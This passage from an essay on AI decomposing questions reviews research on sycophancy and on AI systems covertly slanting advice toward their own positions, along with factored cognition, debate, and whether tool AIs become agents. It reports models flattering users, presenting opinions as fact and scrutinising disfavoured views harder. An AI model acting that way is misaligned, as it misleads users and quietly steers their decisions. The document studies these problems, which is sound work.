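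Not all of this is covert in the usual sense. Grok often began its reply with a flat "No", which tells the user that it disagrees. Pradhan and colleagues counted such replies as undisclosed because Grok presented its verdict as fact rather than opinion. Some of the questions also have fairly good answers. One was whether to stand up in the aisle as soon as a plane lands, and it is sensible for a model to advise against this because the seatbelt sign is still on. This explanation works less well for the question about student debt.

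For the three open models, the researchers also trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict a model's own position from its internal activity. Ministral followed the user's political views closely, yet the probe identified Ministral's own side with 88 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 per cent. When the researchers altered the internal activity linked to disagreement, Qwen's average reply went from 1.29 points in favour of its own side to 1.76 points against it. Ministral's replies also reversed, though about half were garbled when the alteration was at full strength. Muse's replies barely changed. This suggests that, in at least two of the models, the model's own position helped to shape its advice.

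### How values enter unintentionally

A model's position can affect which subquestions it suggests. When asked whether a small team should regularly use pair programming (two people writing code together), Claude Sonnet 5 opposed a blanket rule. When a user wanted the rule, the model asked what problem it would solve, what the research found, and whether "sometimes valuable" had turned into "always default". When a user preferred working alone, the model first gave the strongest case for that preference. It offered to test both users' views, but it tested the view in favor of the rule harder.

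This is one chosen example, and Pradhan and colleagues did not measure subquestions separately. But it shows how statement 5, that whoever does the decisive step brings their own values into the result, could hold without anyone trying to influence the user. If training leaves a model with a preference against pair programming, and the model looks harder for flaws in views it disagrees with, its list of subquestions will favour one side even if nobody told it to.

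A model that simply follows the user avoids this problem but leaves the user's premise untested. If a manager asks how to persuade the team to adopt pair programming, such a model will generate subquestions about who objects, what would win them over and when to announce the change. None of these tests whether the change is a good idea, yet the manager may take a thorough plan as evidence that it is.

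Framing a question also requires models to guess what kind of answer a person wants. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe their assumptions about users. When users asked for personal advice or described personal conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions. The more strongly a model assumed that the user was right, the more it tended to accept the user's framing (ρ = 0.47).

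The researchers suggested that models learn such assumptions from conversations between people, who often want comfort from each other. For messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance, 94 per cent of responses named emotional support or encouragement as what the writer wanted from another person, but only 58 per cent named these as what they would expect from an AI system. The two groups answered differently worded questions, so the wording may have caused some of the gap.

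### When accepting the question is right

If the woman with the bad knee has already thought about her garden and her husband and decided to have the operation, she may only want to know how to prepare for it. An adviser who reopens the decision wastes her time and shows little respect for her judgment. People accepted the framing of most of the requests in ELEPHANT, and Cheng, Yu and colleagues warned that challenging the framing can be inappropriate. A developer who wants a model to challenge more premises also needs a view about what matters in order to decide which ones it should challenge.

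A user's confidence can also be evidence. Someone describing her own marriage knows things she hasn't written down, so it may be reasonable for a model to move a little towards her view. A model that can read two answers itself has less reason to choose one because a stranger is certain about it.

Wording sways people too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), 72 per cent of participants chose a programme that would save 200 of 600 people for certain over a gamble with the same expected result. Only 22 per cent chose the same programme when the description said that 400 people would die. *A moral Turing test* cites the finding that people are less willing to sacrifice one person to save others if they have to push the victim themselves. That is weaker evidence about wording, because pushing someone is a different act from diverting a trolley.

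So a human decomposer would be subject to these effects too. But one person's slant affects only the people they advise, while a popular model could push millions of users in the same direction. Pradhan and colleagues worry about this, although they measured what models wrote, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

### Reducing the effect

Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted framings significantly less often when they told it not to, but that its challenges tended to be superficial. On Reddit disputes, asking for direct advice "even if critical" raised its accuracy from 72 to 75 per cent. For most models, this request worked better than the other methods the researchers tried, including further training on similar disputes.

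A plain instruction can also backfire. When Bhalla and Gligorić told models not to be sycophantic, Llama followed the user's opinion even more. They had more success with ten worked examples that took the model through five steps. The model had to identify what the user was suggesting, consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, reason from general knowledge, answer as if the user had given no opinion, and decide.

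On the debate questions, this reduced Llama's score from 0.97 to 0.07 when the user thought something was "probably" true or false, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 1.40 to 0.02 when the user was certain. It worked less well for Gemma, which still scored 0.37 when the user was certain, and it pushed Claude Haiku further into disagreement, with a score of −0.37. Claude Sonnet, the only model checked for this, still responded to real evidence.

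Separating the verdict from the tone also helps. When Isley and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to engage more warmly with the user's perspective, its leniency score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model reached its verdict first and then revised the wording, the score was 0.48, and the reply still sounded much more receptive than before.

Changing a model's internal activity has had mixed results. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues steered Llama models towards assuming that users wanted information or practical help, which reduced framing acceptance by a small but statistically significant amount. Pradhan and colleagues weakened a model's tendency to favour its own side on moral questions, but its replies then followed the user's values more closely and left the user's premise unexamined.

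The five-step method is similarly limited. It prompts the model to imagine the opposite opinion about the same question, which a small tool could probably do. But a parent who asks whether video games make children smarter may be worried that their son has stopped sleeping, and none of the five steps would lead the model to ask about that.

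## Who could do the framing if AI were limited to tools

A friend of that parent might well have asked how the son was sleeping. Defenders of the plan for bounded tools could respond by leaving such questions to people. They could also break framing itself into small tasks, let tools suggest framings for people to choose from, or allow a system that understands a great deal but has no goals.

### People frame and tools answer

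Aguirre's essay comes closest to this division of labour. People would keep the important decisions, and tools would do much of the work. RAND's base study divided its work in a similar way. A small group decided to ask what a Soviet attack would do to the bombers, and specialists worked out how long it would take to repair a runway.

Leaving the framing to people keeps value judgments where others can argue with them. Anyone who disliked the Warnock Committee's question could read the dissents, write to a member of Parliament and vote. A preference that a model picked up in training is not open to that kind of challenge. Tools could also improve people's framing by producing answers quickly. RAND's team spent years on its calculations. A similar team that got answers in an afternoon could try one question, see where it led and replace it, as Simon's architect does.

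But people would still have to think of the replacement. The people who left out nearly half of their own objectives did so even though they had enough facts. If Dai is right that humans are bad at strategy and philosophy without realising it, quick answers may only make them more confident in a badly chosen question.

Framing also has to happen more than once. If every question splits into ten and the process goes four levels deep, somebody has to write 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 lists of subquestions. At an hour each, that is about 28 weeks of full-time work. A tool could write the routine lists, but questions well below the top level can also involve value judgments. The Warnock Committee's closest vote, nine to seven, was on the last of its four subquestions, which was where researchers could get embryos.

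Leaving the framing to people keeps the values human, but depending on who does the framing, they may be the values of very few people. The British government picked the committee's sixteen members and kept abortion off their agenda. Singer and Wells would have picked ethical experts. Ord's Long Reflection gives the job to humanity, which would need some procedure for agreeing on questions. In the Bonn example, whoever chose the pair of questions could choose the result.

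### Breaking the framing into small tasks

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, proposed building a capable AI system from a tree of helpers, much like the one in a thought experiment by Stuhlmüller's organisation, Ought. A helper who can't see how to divide a question can delegate the task of dividing it. *8.2 Task Decomposition*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, calls this meta-reasoning. If people can divide thinking into tasks, they can also divide the task of working out how to do so. According to the chapter, humans would oversee the splitting at first, and AI systems would later learn it from them.

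The idea can work even when the helpers know nothing about the person asking. If the woman with the bad knee asks a helper how someone should decide about an operation, it could ask three others what patients most often regret, what they forget to ask, and what a patient's family would want to know. The third might answer that the family would want to know who will look after anyone who depends on the patient. That brings in her husband, although none of the helpers knew she was married.

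However, the third helper got its answer from what it knew about families, not from splitting the question. If it had asked another helper how to work out what families want to know, that helper would have faced the same difficulty with less context. At some point a helper has to come up with a subquestion itself. Christiano can accept this because the helpers in his scheme are people, or imitations of people, with common sense. They need only produce a tolerable first split, which others can then criticise. But the scheme would not work with helpers that lacked general understanding.

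Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, doubts that even well-educated helpers would be enough. When people multiply 12 by 17 in their heads, 10 times 17 tends to come to mind, and they can't observe what prompted it. Harth thinks harder subquestions come to mind in the same way, to people who already understand part of the problem, and that no procedure derives them.

One of his examples is choosing a Christmas present for a friend. You start by asking what her hobbies are. You think of several presents, then realise that she would choose better equipment for her hobbies than you would. So you ask what she likes but knows little about. You probably wouldn't have started with that question, because you only thought of it after seeing what was wrong with your first answers. On this account, people think by constantly alternating between asking and answering, and a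 helper with only a short time can't do that many times.

Harth used a simple model to show why this might matter. If each answer increases a person's understanding in proportion to what they already understand, then

understanding after *t* questions = starting understanding × (1 + *c*)^*t*

where *c* is the gain from one answer. Say a helper has time to ask 20 questions, and assistants answer them so well that each answer adds 10 per cent. The helper's understanding grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. A person who works on the problem for years might ask 100,000 quick questions. Even if each answer adds only 0.01 per cent, that person's understanding grows by a factor of about 22,000. I​n practice progress comes in jumps, as Harth pointed out, and nobody has measured *c*, so the numbers only illustrate how much the alternation could matter.

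Harth added that helpers can return only what they write down. A helper may notice something that matters more to the whole problem than the question it received, and leave it out because nobody asked. He concluded that finding the next subquestion might be most of the work of thinking, and that this part largely can't be divided. He gave an 85 per cent chance that Ought would fail to get a group of people, each with at most 30 minutes and no knowledge of the subject, to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook. Ought later turned to building a research assistant, so his prediction was never properly tested. The programming relay and the unsupervised crowds on Turkomatic fit his view, but they had other problems as well.

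Harth relied mainly on watching himself think, which is weak evidence about what machines can do. A language model also cannot reliably show where its subquestions come from, yet Wu and colleagues copied the skill of splitting school maths problems into a small model. Harth could say that the small model learned a new mental step from many examples, which is how he thinks people acquire theirs. His argument is therefore compatible with a machine that frames questions well, but it counts against the hope that combining many small tasks will produce this skill when no single helper has it.

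### Many framings to choose from

A tool that can't identify the best framing might still produce many to choose from. A town council considering closing a street to cars could receive separate lists of subquestions about journey times, children's safety when crossing, shopkeepers' income and disabled residents. Councillors could then pick one list or combine several. This would help because people recognise considerations they would never have recalled. The approach also suits small models, since even a very small one could list most of the moral criteria that experts had written.

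Having more suggestions helps most when they come from independent sources. If each of ten tools has a 20 per cent chance of proposing the framing that the council needs, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. But tools that learned from similar text tend to miss the same framings. If there is a 30 per cent chance that none of them could propose the right one, the figure drops to 62 per cent, and adding more tools can never raise it above 70 per cent.

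This approach keeps people from being stuck with the first framing that comes to mind. But the tool's designer still decides how many framings to show, which comes first, and when two are different enough to list separately. A designer who asks for a balanced list must also decide what it should balance. Even ten framings of the street closure might all assume that the council should do something about traffic. When giving advice, some models look harder for flaws in views they disagree with. Such a model could also describe the framings it disfavours a little less attractively.

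The people choosing a framing also have to recognise a better one, and a study of research proposals suggests that even experts find a similar task hard. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals that a language model had written. At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53 per cent of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement was 68 per cent among the preferences they felt strongly about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. The council would probably choose better if its members talked before they voted, though the 68 per cent also reflects leaving out the judgments that the researchers were unsure of.

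AI systems could also argue about the framing. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The debaters break their arguments into steps, and the judge may need to check only the step they dispute. Harth was more hopeful about debate than about trees of helpers, because debaters who already understand a problem can supply good subquestions from the start. He put the chance that an ideal version would work at about 60 per cent. But systems that understand the whole problem are not bounded tools. And in Ought's experiment with film reviews, the judges often failed to notice a missing key step, even though a second expert was trying to expose the gap.

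### A system that understands but has no goals

Several people who prefer tools never required a tool to lack general understanding, although the argument against bounded tools assumes that it does. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, popularised the contrast between tool AI and agent AI in 2012 with the example of Google Maps, which displays a route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. A tool in this sense could know almost everything, as long as it left the acting to someone else.

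The engineer Eric Drexler developed a related idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). His Comprehensive AI Services would together be able to do any task that people can, including designing new services. Each service would do a bounded job with limited time and resources, so no single agent would need to pursue its own goals across the whole range of tasks. Drexler stressed that a bounded job can draw on very broad knowledge. A good translation may depend on knowing about law, cookery or football, but the job still ends when the text is finished. Writing subquestions could be a service of the same kind.

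In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would combine a model of the world, which generates theories to explain observations, with a machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They analysed agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and their design would keep the intelligence and remove as much as possible of the other two. They thought that training systems to imitate or please people would probably produce unwanted goals, so their system would learn to explain what people say without adopting it as its own view.

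Aguirre's definition of a tool is the loosest. He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, so a system that is weak in any one of these can count as a tool. He would apply stricter rules to systems that are strong in two of them than to systems that are strong in only one. He also wants a limit on computing power, which might rule out a very capable decomposer even if it had little autonomy.

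| What makes a system a tool | Could a general decomposer be one? |
|---|---|
| It knows about only one subject | No |
| It sees only a small part of the problem | No, unless the whole problem fits into that part |
| It displays results and leaves the acting to people (Karnofsky) | Yes, if a person decides what to do with its subquestions |
| It does a bounded job with limited time and resources (Drexler) | Yes, if it writes a list on request and then stops |
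| It explains and predicts, without goals (Bengio and colleagues) | Yes, if someone else says what makes a subquestion good |
| It lacks high autonomy, generality or intelligence (Aguirre) | Yes, if its autonomy is low |

So the claim that tools cannot do the decisive step is true under the first two definitions and false under the other four. Someone who chose tools out of fear of systems with goals can allow a general decomposer, but this is harder for someone who wanted every part to be simple enough for people to understand. Aguirre seems to have both reasons. His definition permits a general decomposer with little autonomy, but in the engineering he recommends, no single component comes near human-level general intelligence.

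Framing still depends on values even if the AI is allowed general understanding. A Scientist AI could estimate how much the answer to each of 75 questions would change the estimated risk of extinction, as McCaslin and colleagues asked forecasters to do, but someone would first have to specify that extinction was the outcome that mattered. People could turn that choice into a prediction too, by asking which outcome a committee would care about most after a year of discussion. They would then have to choose the committee and decide who would brief it. A system without goals can also have leanings. If its training made reports about cost more prominent than reports about loneliness, its subquestions may reflect that.

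It may also be hard to keep a good decomposer from becoming part of an agent. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which choose their own actions will outperform those that don't, partly because they can choose what to learn and what to compute next. Choosing the next subquestion is one such choice. If software passes each subquestion to an executor, returns the result to the decomposer and asks what to do next, the combination is an agent, much like the planner-executor pairs that Dong and colleagues tested. Having a person read and approve every list would prevent this, but with 1,111 lists that person would be strongly tempted to stop reading them.

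### What general models can do now

Recent research on "taste", meaning good judgment about what to study and how, tests something close to framing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI system always wrote the code and ran the experiments. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

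Choosing the next experiment in light of earlier results is a way of choosing subquestions, and it involves the alternation between asking and answering that Harth thought so important. A general model can now do this better than experts in at least one field. But Jaffe and Sherburn set the problems themselves, and they say they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. None of the 540 final model submissions they labelled had a major component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions.

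On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring rule, so models had to work out what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Four problems are too few to be confident about the drop, and the experts had known the scoring rule. Still, deciding what counts as an answer is part of framing, and this result suggests that models lose some of their advantage when they have to do it.

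Models do worse at judging proposals. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher had a strong and clear preference, and estimated that other researchers would agree with 77 per cent of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 per cent. Guessing would match 50 per cent on average, but with so few pairs it could easily score anywhere from 40 to 60. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so progress on other tasks evidently hasn't brought much progress on this one.

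Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. A researcher might prefer a proposal that answers the question less directly but would teach people more. If this finding holds up, it is the same weakness models show when they accept a user's framing, and it would matter a great deal in a model that decomposes tasks.

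The results in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) look more favourable to models. The researchers had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared these with what human researchers published in 2026. The models matched the humans in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. However, a model scores well on this test by predicting what a field will do next. A proposal that changed the field's question would score badly unless human researchers had the same idea within the year, so the result may not mean that choosing the large question is the easy part.

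These results may not carry over to moral questions, each for a different reason. In TasteVal, a model that picks a poor experiment gets a poor score within hours and can try something else. An ethics committee gets no such score when it asks the wrong question. TASTE is closer to the moral case because it relies on human judgment, but Baig and colleagues had to look for cases on which researchers agreed. That is reasonable when most disagreements come from misreading or from different guesses about what will work. But members of the Warnock Committee, who had read the same evidence and talked for two years, still disagreed about whether scientists should create embryos for study. A test built from the cases on which they agreed would leave that question out.
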